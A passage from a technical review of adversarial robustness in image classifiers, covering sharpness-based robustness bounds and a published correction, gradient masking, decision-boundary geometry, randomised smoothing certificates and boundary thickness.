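Sharpness measures how the loss responds to changes in the weights, but an attacker changes the input. Any argument that flat weights protect against attacks has to convert one change into the other. This conversion is exact in a single linear layer, and Walter and colleagues used it to derive a robustness guarantee for whole networks. The guarantee is wrong, for a reason that Opazo identified in September 2026. Walter and colleagues' experiments still explain much about why flat weights do not ensure robustness.

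### Turning an input change into a weight change

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Suppose an attacker adds a vector d to the input. Unless x is zero, some matrix A satisfies d = Ax, for example A = dxᵀ/‖x‖². Substituting Ax for d gives

W(x + d) = W(x + Ax) = (W + WA)x

The left side is the changed input with the original weights, and the right side is the original input with changed weights.

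In the cat-and-dog classifier, adding (−1, 1) moves the picture at (3, 1) to (2, 2), which lies on the decision boundary. The matching weight change replaces the cat weights (1, 0) with (0.7, −0.1) and the dog weights (0, 1) with (0.3, 1.1), so the original picture also scores 2 for both classes. The weight change has a length of 0.45, which here is the length of the input change (1.41) divided by the length of the input (3.16).

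In a deep network, Walter and colleagues apply this identity to the last layer, whose inputs are the features h. To limit how far a change to the network's input can move the features, they assume that the features never move more than L times as far as the input, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers, and that the feature vector has a length of at least r. An input change of length δ then moves the features by at most a fraction Lδ/r of their length. The matching change to the last layer's weights is at most the same fraction of the weights' length.

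Petzka and colleagues had used the identity to explain performance on new data. They considered a minimum of the average loss and changed each feature vector by adding a randomly rotated copy of it, scaled to a fraction Δ of its length. If the correct labels don't change nearby, this raises the average loss by about Δ²κ/(2m), where κ is the exact relative sharpness and m is the number of features.

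That result averages over directions and over training examples, and either average cancels the slope of the loss. A random direction points uphill as often as downhill. At a minimum of the loss, the slopes for the different examples also add up to zero if the same matrix A acts on all of them. An attacker picks the worst direction separately for each image, so neither cancellation applies. The division by m, the number of features, also disappears. With 512 features, as in ResNet-18, a random direction has on average 1/512 of the total curvature, but a single bad direction could have nearly all of it.

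### The claimed robustness radius

The guarantee starts from the closed form given earlier for the simplified relative sharpness of the last layer, here with its last factor written as a sum over the class probabilities pⱼ:

κ = ‖W‖² ‖h‖² Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

The sum measures the model's uncertainty. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, (k − 1)/k, when all k classes are equally likely. For the cat picture at (3, 1), it is 0.21.

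The correct label does not appear in this formula. It affects the slope of the loss but drops out when the slope is differentiated again. Two inputs with equally long features and the same probabilities therefore have the same relative sharpness, even if the model is right about one and wrong about the other.

Walter and colleagues then expand the loss around the current weights. If the features move by a fraction Δ of their length, the loss rises by at most

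Δ‖W‖‖∇ℓ‖ + Δ²κ/2 + a remainder

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the last-layer weights. The first term comes from the slope and the second from the curvature. They dropped the first term on the grounds that the network is at a minimum. After bounding the remainder and inserting Lδ/r for Δ, they arrived at this limit on the rise in loss, for inputs no longer than 1:

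δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmL⁶/(24r³)

The robustness radius is the largest δ that keeps this expression below a chosen tolerance ε. Lower sharpness gives a larger radius, but the radius cannot exceed its value at κ = 0, which is (r/L)(24ε/(kmL³))^(1/3). With 10 classes, 512 features, r = 1, L = 10 and ε = 0.1, even a perfectly flat last layer would have a radius of only about 0.0008.

The bound is meant to show how sharpness affects robustness, not to be tight. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, contains the same bound and notes that computing L exactly is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method.

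### The missing slope

At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the training examples sum to zero, but the guarantee requires each example's gradient to be zero. For softmax with cross-entropy, the gradient for one example is (p − e)hᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities, h is the feature vector, and e has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If h isn't zero, this gradient is zero only when the model gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, which is impossible with finite weights.

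In Opazo's counterexample, described earlier, two examples with label 1 and one with label 0 share the input 1. The prediction depends only on b, the weight for class 1 minus the weight for class 0, and the average loss is lowest at b = ln 2, or about 0.693. At that point, the slopes of the three examples' losses with respect to b are −1/3, −1/3 and +2/3, which sum to zero although none of them is zero.

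When the input of a label-1 example drops from 1 to 0.99, the slope of its loss with respect to the input, −0.693/3 = −0.231, raises the loss by 0.00231. Curvature adds only about 0.000005. The published bound includes the curvature but not the slope, so it underestimates the increase by a factor of more than 210. For a tolerance of 0.0001, it certifies a radius of 0.0299, but this step of 0.01, about a third of that radius, raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

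Smaller steps make the mismatch worse. Cutting the step to a tenth reduces the slope's contribution to a tenth but the curvature term to a hundredth. A bound made only of squared and cubed terms therefore fails for small enough steps around any example whose slope isn't zero.

Opazo also checked whether this matters in trained networks by testing five ResNets, trained on CIFAR-10, on 2,048 test images each, for a total of 10,240 model-image pairs. For each pair, Opazo moved the last-layer features in the direction that raises the loss fastest and compared the actual rise in loss with the curvature term. The last two columns of the table give the medians.

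| Feature change, as a share of feature length | Pairs where the loss rose by more than the curvature term | Slope term divided by curvature term | Repaired bound divided by true rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.3% | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 1% | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

With a tolerance of 0.10, the radius computed from curvature alone was too large for 24.43% of the pairs. It probably held for the rest because the simplified formula overestimates the curvature, which can make up for the missing slope at larger steps. These tests changed features directly, so they don't measure how often pixel attacks would break the guarantee.

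### The repaired bound

Opazo's repaired bound, whose tightness the last column of the table shows, puts the slope back. For any feature change d, the loss rises by at most

‖g‖‖d‖ + D²‖d‖²/8

Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to the features, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. The second term follows from a fact about variance. Along any direction, the curvature of the loss equals the variance of the class weights in that direction, with each class counted according to its probability. A variance is never more than a quarter of the squared range, so the curvature is at most D²/4 everywhere. That makes a remainder term unnecessary. Solving for the largest change that stays within a tolerance ε gives the radius

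ρ = 2ε / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²ε/2))

In the three-example case, the certified radius for a tolerance of 0.0001 shrinks from 0.0299 to 0.00043.

The bound can also guarantee that the classifier's answer stays correct within some radius. If the loss is below ln 2, or 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the classifier picks it. The cat picture at (3, 1) has a loss of 0.13, which leaves a tolerance of 0.57. The formula then gives a radius of 1.21, not far below the true input margin of 1.41. In a deep network, this radius is a distance between features. Converting it to a distance between images requires dividing by L, which remains hard to estimate.

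The repaired bound doesn't include relative sharpness, so the guarantee doesn't require measuring flatness. The bound still depends on confidence, because the slope ‖g‖ is at most (1 − p)D, where p is the probability of the correct class. A confident, correct prediction therefore has a stable loss close to the input, but the small slope matters less at larger distances.

Walter and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to Opazo. Without the radius, their paper no longer proves its main claim that flatness implies "local but not global adversarial robustness". Losing the radius does not affect the closed form for last-layer curvature or the experiments, which measured losses and sharpness directly and didn't rely on the bound.

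### Multiplying the last layer by a constant

One of those experiments changed the sharpness of a trained network by multiplying its last-layer weights by a factor s. Walter and colleagues ran a weak attack of 25 steps, each of length 0.001, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and recorded the altered images. The network's robust accuracy was still 90.33% after the attack. They then fed the same images to copies of the network with s between 0.25 and 50.

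The larger s was, the less the loss rose during the attack, and at the largest values most of the increases were close to zero. For one image, the loss climbed from the first step at s = 0.5, but at s = 50 it stayed nearly constant until a "take-off point" and then rose sharply.

This doesn't show that flattening a network makes it more robust, because scaling the last layer's weights moves no decision boundary if that layer has no bias (a constant added to each logit). Doubling the cat-and-dog weights moved none for the same reason. With a bias, the boundary can shift slightly, because the weights grow relative to the bias. The paper's derivation leaves the bias out.

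The cat-and-dog classifier has no bias, so the effect is easy to compute. The last two columns show the loss on two altered versions of the cat picture, one just inside the boundary and one just outside it.

| s | Relative sharpness at (3, 1) | Loss at (3, 1) | Loss at (2.1, 1.9), answer "cat" | Loss at (1.9, 2.1), answer "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
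| 10 | 0.000008 | about 0 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 50 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.00005 | 10.0 |

At s = 50, the loss is practically zero right up to the boundary and about 10 just beyond it. Scaling has made the loss more stable on one side and much higher on the other, but the predicted labels are as easy to change as before, so a stable loss does not guarantee a stable label.

The table also shows why the loss takes off where it does. As s grows, the loss becomes a plateau that ends at the decision boundary, so the plateau's width measures how far the attack must move the input to change the answer. Walter and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, images with lower sharpness in the unscaled network had wider plateaus. The correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Within one network, sharpness at an input can therefore partly indicate how hard that input is to attack,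 presumably because the model tends to be more confident about inputs far from the boundary. Sharpness does not help compare the robustness of two networks whose logits have different scales.

Relative sharpness doesn't always fall as s rises, although the paper describes smaller factors as giving sharper networks. In the table, it is lower at s = 0.25 than at s = 1 because shrinking the weights reduces ‖W‖² faster than it increases the uncertainty. With two classes, relative sharpness peaks when the scaled logit margin is about 2.4. The paper's description fits networks whose margins start well above 2.4, as they usually do after long training.

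The repaired bound also depends on s. Multiplying the cat-and-dog weights by 10 multiplies D by 10, and the radius within which the bound guarantees the answer at (3, 1) falls from 1.21 to 0.17. The guarantee remains valid, but the true margin is still 1.41, so a smaller certified radius doesn't mean the classifier is more fragile.

### Flatness that hides from attacks

Scaling can also produce a misleading correlation between flatness and measured robustness. Walter and colleagues attacked the scaled ResNet-18 with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. The original network had a robust accuracy of 0%. At s = 100, robust accuracy was 93%, the same as accuracy without an attack. Across the scaled copies, lower sharpness correlated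 strongly with higher robust accuracy.

None of the scaled copies had become robust. Every adversarial image that had fooled the original network also fooled them. Attacking the copies directly had failed because the attack had no direction to follow, a problem known as gradient masking.

In the cat-and-dog classifier with s = 100, the logit margin at (3, 1) is 200, so "dog" gets a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both the probability and the slope to zero.

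A study that used only this attack could report an almost perfect relationship between flatness and robustness among networks that are all equally fragile. One way to catch this mistake is to test whether adversarial images transfer from one network to another, as the paper did.

### Sharp at the boundary, flat beyond it

Walter and colleagues also measured relative sharpness at each step of an ordinary PGD attack. It rose to a peak, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept climbing. They called the flat region at the end of the path the "uncanny valley" because the model is confidently wrong there, yet its loss surface looks as flat as it does around a good prediction.

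The closed form explains the whole pattern. This table shows the cat picture moving in a straight line across the boundary, with s = 1. The slope is how fast the loss for the correct label, "cat", changes with the input.

| Input | Probability of "cat" | Loss | Relative sharpness | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.88 | 0.13 | 4.2 | 0.17 |
| (2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 8.0 | 0.71 |
| (1, 3) | 0.12 | 2.13 | 4.2 | 1.25 |
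| (0, 4) | 0.02 | 4.02 | 1.1 | 1.39 |
| (−1, 5) | 0.002 | 6.00 | 0.26 | 1.41 |

Sharpness is highest at the decision boundary, where the model's predictions are least certain, and falls beyond it because the model's confidence in the wrong answer grows.

The paper's claim that gradients nearly vanish in these valleys is true if the loss is computed for the label the model predicts. For the correct label, the slope is close to its maximum, as the last column shows. The valley is flat only in that it has little curvature, and the loss there still changes quickly with the input. The guarantee leaves out the slope, which reflects the same confusion of low curvature with low slope.

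The pattern held in all four architectures that the 2024 version tested on CIFAR-10: ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, VGG11 and DenseNet121. Sharpness began to fall around the third of ten steps. On CIFAR-100 the unaltered images were already in fairly sharp regions, but the attack again ended in a flat one.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, moved the valley further away. In the 2024 version, Walter and colleagues trained WideResNets against attacks with limits from 1/255 to 8/255 per pixel. Under a 20-step attack with a limit of 12/255, the networks trained against the weakest attacks still reached the valley, though later than usual, but those trained with limits above 5/255 stayed in sharp regions. A 50-step attack with a limit of 24/255 brought the more robust networks into flat regions too. The effect was weaker in three chat models with 7 billion weights,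 and in one of them, Llama 2, attacked prompts mostly stayed in comparatively sharp regions. Walter and colleagues suspected that the available text attacks were too weak to move the prompts further.

On CIFAR-10, a single sharpness threshold separated clean from adversarial images for a WideResNet with 92% accuracy. This result is preliminary, and an attacker who knows about the threshold could probably get around it. In the table, the misclassified input (1, 3) has the same sharpness as the original picture, so no sharpness threshold could distinguish an attack that stops there from the original.

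All of this concerns the last layer. Walter and colleagues argue that this is enough because, in a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the earlier layers get their curvature from the last one. Linear maps have no curvature of their own, and ReLUs have none except at the kink, so if the curvature with respect to the logits is zero, the curvature within every earlier layer must also be zero. They also estimated relative sharpness in four earlier layers of a WideResNet on 500 images and saw the same rise and fall.

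According to a footnote in the paper, the argument doesn't hold for transformers, because attention can introduce curvature. The argument also covers only curvature within each layer. Curvature that involves two layers at once depends partly on the slope of the loss, which is steep at a confidently wrong input, so the full Hessian there needn't be close to zero.

### Confidence as a confounder

A flat loss surface can therefore be a by-product of high confidence. A more confident network may look flatter than a less confident one without performing any better on new data or under attack.

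Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, made this case for performance on new data. Under cross-entropy, growing weights push the loss towards zero exponentially fast, which shrinks the Hessian more than the larger weights enlarge it. Weight decay holds the weights back, so it should make networks sharper even though it usually helps them on new data. Granziol tested this with logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits:

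| Weight decay | Validation accuracy | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Mean Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.48% | 12.26 | 0.0132 |
| 0.0001 | 94.00% | 14.17 | 0.0153 |
| 0.0005 | 94.08% | 15.84 | 0.0171 |

The sharper logistic regression models were more accurate. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so the differences can't come from training reaching a better or worse minimum. The gains in accuracy are small, but the same pattern appeared in a network with one hidden layer, where weight decay raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.7% and increased the largest eigenvalue. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, an optimiser that averages its weights over time found solutions that were about 30 times as sharp as those of SGD and did better on test data.

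Confidence also changes during training. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* derives the exact Hessian trace for a convolutional layer followed by averaging, and this trace contains the same factor Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). With ten classes, the factor starts at about 0.9 in an untrained network and falls towards zero as its predictions become more confident. A drop in sharpness during training may therefore be due almost entirely to growing confidence.

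The clearest warning against judging robustness by flatness comes from Walter and colleagues, who compared an adversarially trained ResNet with an ordinary one. The adversarially trained network's plateaus were about 20 times as wide, so attacks had to go much further to raise the loss. Yet its Hessian trace was about 1.0, against 0.6 for the ordinary network. The far more robust network was therefore slightly sharper, and ranking the two by flatness would favor the less robust one. Walter and colleagues attribute the greater sharpness to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence.

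Walter and colleagues proved that, as with cross-entropy, the last-layer Hessian for squared error on the probabilities and for common versions of focal loss, which gives more weight to hard examples, vanishes as confidence in the correct class grows. Their proof doesn't cover label smoothing, which trains the model to leave some probability for the other classes. They conclude that a useful measure would have to separate the stability of the features from the confidence of the final classifier, which the last-layer formula doesn't do.

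### Training a network to be sharp

Changing sharpness during training may be a better test of whether it matters. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tried this for performance on new data in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They started with grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, relative sharpness stayed high while the network was memorising and fell steeply around the time it began to generalise.

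Since timing alone can't establish a cause, Han and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards high simplified relative sharpness. The networks took longer to generalise, even in settings where grokking doesn't normally occur, such as ResNets on CIFAR-10 and language models on a sentiment task. They concluded that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation.

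Opazo objected that this reward doesn't depend only on the function the network computes. Because the reward uses the simplified formula, training can increase it by adding an ever larger shared vector to the last-layer weights of every class, without changing any prediction. In five CIFAR-10 runs that left the vector unconstrained, its size passed Opazo's threshold for runaway growth at the fourth epoch.

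The same defect can make models with matching predictions diverge after training. Opazo built 45 pairs of such models, using a shared vector to make the simplified value 100 times as large in one model as in the other. After one training step with the reward, the two models in every pair made different predictions. In the five pairs of fully trained ResNets, the largest difference in any predicted probability was between 0.990 and 1.000. When the reward used the centred formula, which removes the shared vector, the two models' predictions still matched to within rounding error. Opazo deliberately exaggerated the gap between the models, since in ordinary ResNets the simplified value started only 10 to 12% above the centred one.

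In Opazo's longer CIFAR-10 runs, the reward lowered test accuracy by 10.61 percentage points on average. Accuracy rose by 11.90 points after the reward was switched off and the optimiser settings changed on schedule. But the networks didn't consistently memorise first and generalise later. Three of the five memorised the training data without falling ten points behind on test data, and the other two fell that far behind without memorising. The full pattern appeared in one of five runs with one version of the centred reward and in two of five with another.

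The reward also favours low-confidence predictions, because it contains the factor Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). The lower accuracy could come from this preference for low confidence rather than from sharpness. Opazo's experiments leave open whether flatness is necessary for generalisation.

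## Distance to the decision boundary

Unlike sharpness, the input margin depends only on where the decision boundary lies. But nobody knows an efficient way to compute it exactly for a deep network, so researchers rely on estimates and bounds.

### Input, logit and feature margins

The input margin, the distance from an input to the decision boundary, depends on the definition of length. Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates. Many attack studies instead use the largest change to any single coordinate (in an image, a colour value). The smallest change that brings the cat picture at (3, 1) to a tie lowers x₁ by 1 and raises x₂ by 1, so its margin is 1.41 by the first definition and 1 by the second.

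The logit margin, the gap between the two highest scores, can be calculated directly from the model's output for any prediction. But it isn't a distance, and doubling all the weights doubles it.

The feature margin is the distance to the decision boundary in the last hidden layer. It has an exact formula because the final layer is linear, which makes the boundary between any two classes flat in feature space. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, give the distance to the boundary between the chosen class i and another class j as

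(zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

where z stands for the logits and w for the last-layer weight vectors. The feature margin is the smallest of these distances. If all the weight vectors are equally far apart, it equals the logit margin divided by a constant, so the two margins put a model's inputs in the same order.

The feature margin doesn't change when the last layer is scaled up, but it grows in proportion to the features. If we rescale an earlier layer to multiply the features by 10 and divide the last layer's weights by 10, the feature margin grows tenfold while every answer stays the same.

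### A first-order estimate

The slope of the logit margin gives a quick estimate of the input margin. Let m(x) be the chosen class's logit minus the runner-up's, so that the boundary lies where m = 0. For a small change δ,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m · δ

where ∇m is the gradient of m with respect to the input. A change of length t lowers m fastest when it points directly against the gradient, and it then lowers m by about t‖∇m‖. Setting the result to zero gives

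t ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖

In the cat-and-dog classifier, m = x₁ − x₂, so the gradient is (1, −1) and the estimate is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, which is exact because m is linear. Doubling the weights doubles both the logit margin and its gradient, so the estimate stays the same. With more than two classes, the runner-up may not have the nearest boundary, so it is safer to compute the estimate for each class other than the predicted one and take the smallest.

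The estimate can be far off when the gradient changes on the way to the boundary. Suppose a classifier labels inputs "cat" inside a circle of radius 2, with m = 4 − ‖x‖². The gradient has length 2‖x‖. At a distance of 1.8 from the centre, the estimate is 0.21 and the true margin is 0.2. At a distance of 1, the estimate is 1.5 and the true margin is 1. At a distance of 0.1, where m is nearly flat, the estimate is about 20 and the true margin is 1.9.

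### Bounds from attacks and certificates

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the input margin. If an attacker finds an input at distance 1.1 that receives a different answer, the margin can't be more than 1.1. It may be much less, because the attacker may have missed a closer input that also receives a different answer. A failed attack gives no bound.

A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain length alters the answer, so that length is a lower bound on the margin. One simple certificate replaces the local gradient in the estimate with L, the steepest slope of m anywhere. Moving a distance t changes m by at most Lt, so the margin is at least m/L. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound in its theory. In the circle example, the steepest slope inside the circle is 4, so the input at distance 1 from the centre has a certified margin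 of 3/4. The attack at 1.1 gives an upper bound, so the true margin is between 0.75 and 1.1.

The gap between the two bounds is often wide for large networks. Ngnawé and colleagues report that exact verification is practical only up to about 100,000 activations, so they estimated margins with FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change. To check these estimates, they calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255, then compared it with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The two figures differed on average by 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 for CIFAR-100 models. However, both figures come from attacks, so both could overestimate the true margins.

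### Why random noise rarely reaches the boundary

Suppose the boundary is flat and an input lies at distance r from it. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Movement parallel to the boundary makes no difference, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates the input has. The answer flips if this number exceeds r, which happens with probability

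Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which gives 3,072 coordinates. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1, the distance to the boundary is r = 0.5, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1 in each coordinate. The noise then has a length of about 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5, eleven times the distance to the boundary. The flip probability is still only Φ(−5), or about 3 × 10⁻⁷, because almost all of that length runs parallel to the boundary. An attacker who knows the shortest direction to the boundary needs a change of length only 0.5. Random noise would have to be about 24 times as long as that to flip the answer even 1% of the time.

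Passing a noise test is therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack. At r = 0.25, the same noise flips the answer 0.6% of the time, so a tester who tried 100 noisy copies would have a better than even chance of seeing no flips. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) includes this rarity in its definition of an attack, because if adversarial changes were not a very small subset of all possible changes, a few samples of random noise would be enough to find one.

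### Curved boundaries and uneven noise

The formula Φ(−r/σ) fails when the boundary curves, and in high dimensions even a slight curve matters. In the CIFAR-10 example, noise moves the image about 5.5 sideways. Suppose the boundary is a sphere of radius 100 and the image lies inside it, 0.5 from the surface. Moving 5.5 sideways brings the image closer to the surface by about 5.5²/200 = 0.15, which leaves a distance of 0.35 and raises the flip probability to about 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the image lies 0.5 outside the same sphere, the surface curves away from it, so the distance grows to 0.65 and the flip probability drops to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

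Two images can both have an input margin of 0.5, so that the same size of attack defeats them, while noise changes the classifier's prediction millions of times as often for one as for the other. Scher and Trügler (2022) use two-dimensional drawings to make this argument in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, and conclude that the distance to the nearest adversarial example isn't a valid measure of robustness to accidental disturbances.

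Their second objection applies even to flat boundaries. Real noise is often stronger in some directions than in others, so σ in the formula has to be the standard deviation of the noise perpendicular to the boundary. Suppose the noise in each coordinate of the cat picture at (3, 1) has standard deviation 1. If the noise in the two coordinates is independent, the answer flips 8% of the time. If both coordinates always rise and fall together, as they might when the light changes, the picture moves parallel to the boundary and the answer never flips. If one always rises by as much as the other falls, the answer flips 16% of the time.

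Scher and Trügler tested whether this matters for trained classifiers, using a random forest on Iris (a small set of flower measurements) and a neural network on Ionosphere (radar readings with 32 continuous features). For each test example, they drew 10,000 noisy copies and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Ranking the examples by this count gave a partly different order from ranking them by distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the level of agreement depended on the assumed noise strength. On Iris, correlating the noise across features also changed the results.

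The sampling error in an estimated flip rate depends on the number of draws, not on the number of input coordinates. This contradicts the expectation that this sampling method would fail for inputs with many coordinates because it would need too many draws. The harder problems are that some flips are too rare to observe and that the method requires knowing what the real noise looks like.

### How close real boundaries are

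Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured boundaries around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. They used ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training against changes of length 0.5. For each image, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on up to 50 perpendicular directions. The table gives accuracy after a change of a given length along the first or tenth of these directions.

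| Length of change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.40% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

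With ordinary training, a typical image lies about 0.1 from the boundary. Adversarial training increases the typical distance to between 0.5 and 1. In both cases, the distance grows slowly as the search adds directions, and it is not much longer along the tenth direction than along the first.

The search found 50 directions for every image. Ignoring limits on pixel values, a linear classifier with ten classes would have at most nine, because only nine flat boundaries separate the chosen class from the others. The boundaries of these networks must therefore bend around the images. Paiton and colleagues take their results as evidence that adversarial examples are not isolated points and do not come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

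This finding is consistent with random noise rarely producing adversarial changes. Fifty directions are a small fraction of 3,072, so a random change of length 0.5 moves an image only about 0.06 within any given set of 50.

Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions within the space spanned by each set of perpendicular directions. The boundary was usually close in these directions too. They kept only boundary points with valid pixel values, which left at least 40% of the directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary is probably farther away in many of the excluded directions, so the average over the rest may understate its distance.

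The paper reports curvature at ten boundary points for each of 50 images, measured on versions of the networks with smooth activation functions. At every point, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. Curvature was stronger in the directions that the attack found than in random ones, and adversarial training made the boundary flatter. In ordinary networks, the average curvature near images tended to be negative. The paper's sign convention is ambiguous, but a remark about nearest boundary points implies that negative curvature means the boundary bends away from the image. If so, noise should change the network's classification of these images less often than it would with a flat boundary at the same distance.

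### Randomised smoothing

The flat-boundary formula can also be used to calculate the distance to the boundary from how often noise changes a classifier's answer. If noise with σ = 0.5 changes the answer 10% of the time, a flat boundary must be 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 away, since Φ(−1.28) is 10%. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turned this calculation into a guarantee that holds for boundaries of any shape.

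Their method starts with any classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f chooses most often for noisy copies of the input. Let p₁ be the share of copies that get the most common class and p₂ the share that get the second most common. No change to the input shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer of g. With two classes, p₂ = 1 − p₁ and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p₁), which gives 0.64 in the example. If the other 10% of the copies split evenly between two classes, the radius rises to 0.73.

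The guarantee holds because a flat boundary is the worst case. Among two-class classifiers with 90% agreement at some input, agreement falls fastest for the one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the input's movement. After a move of length t, its agreement is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − t/σ), which is 74% at t = 0.32 and 50% at t = 0.64, so no classifier with the same starting agreement can lose its majority after a shorter move. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the agreement rates alone.

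Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure. The network classifies 100,000 noisy copies of the image, and the method calculates a lower confidence limit for p₁ from the results. If this limit is one half or less, the method abstains. Otherwise it uses the limit in the formula, with a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the limit is slightly below 1, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. Certifying larger changes requires stronger noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

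The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial input for the smoothed classifier (*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, 2020). The original classifier f may still have adversarial examples much closer to the input. It must also classify heavily noisy images well, so developers usually train it on noisy images. In a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28, so certifying robustness to changes of length 0.64 requires f to perform well under noise about 43 times as long.

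In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified that 49% of ImageNet test images would be classified correctly under any change shorter than 0.5. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of that length would alter each colour value by about a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

### Boundary thickness

The input margin ignores how quickly a network's probabilities change near the boundary. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a measure that includes this information:

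1. Take a training image and attack it until the network assigns it to another class.
2. Draw a straight line between the original and the altered image.
3. At each point on the line, subtract the probability of the second class from that of the first.
4. Measure the length of the part where this difference lies between two limits, α and β.

Boundary thickness is the average of this length over many images. Yang and colleagues mostly set α = 0 and β = 0.75 and averaged over 320 images. With β = 1 and a line that ends at the nearest boundary point, the length equals the input margin, so thickness generalises margin.

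In the cat-and-dog classifier, the difference in probability reaches 0.75 when the logit margin is ln 7, or 1.95. The thickness is the distance from the boundary at which this happens, 1.95/√2 = 1.38. Doubling the weights halves the thickness to 0.69 without moving the boundary, so thickness depends on confidence, just as sharpness does.

Yang and colleagues compared three ways of training several architectures on CIFAR-10. Decision boundaries were thinnest without weight decay, thicker with it, and thickest with mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. Accuracy on corrupted images increased in the same order for every architecture. Among adversarially trained ResNet-18s, boundary thickness separated more robust models from less robust ones, but the average margin did not. The researchers had to approximate the margin along the direction of an attack, so this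 comparison may understate how well the exact margin would separate the models.

The networks' confidence could explain part of this pattern. Weight decay keeps the weights small, and mixup trains networks to predict intermediate probabilities between classes. Boundaries also became thinner each time the learning rate dropped during training, when networks typically become more confident.

Yang and colleagues also thickened boundaries with "noisy mixup", which sometimes blends a training image with pure noise and assigns the noise to a class of its own. Compared with ordinary mixup on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on corrupted images from 78.5% to 83.6% and accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel from 2.0% to 11.7%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 96.0% to 94.4%. The gains may not come from thicker boundaries, since the network also saw noise during training.

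### When the logit margin ranks inputs correctly

Attacking every input to find its margin is too slow for a deployed system, but the logit margin requires no extra computation. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if ranking its inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin. They proved that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every attack size, some threshold on the logit margin separates the vulnerable inputs from the robust ones.

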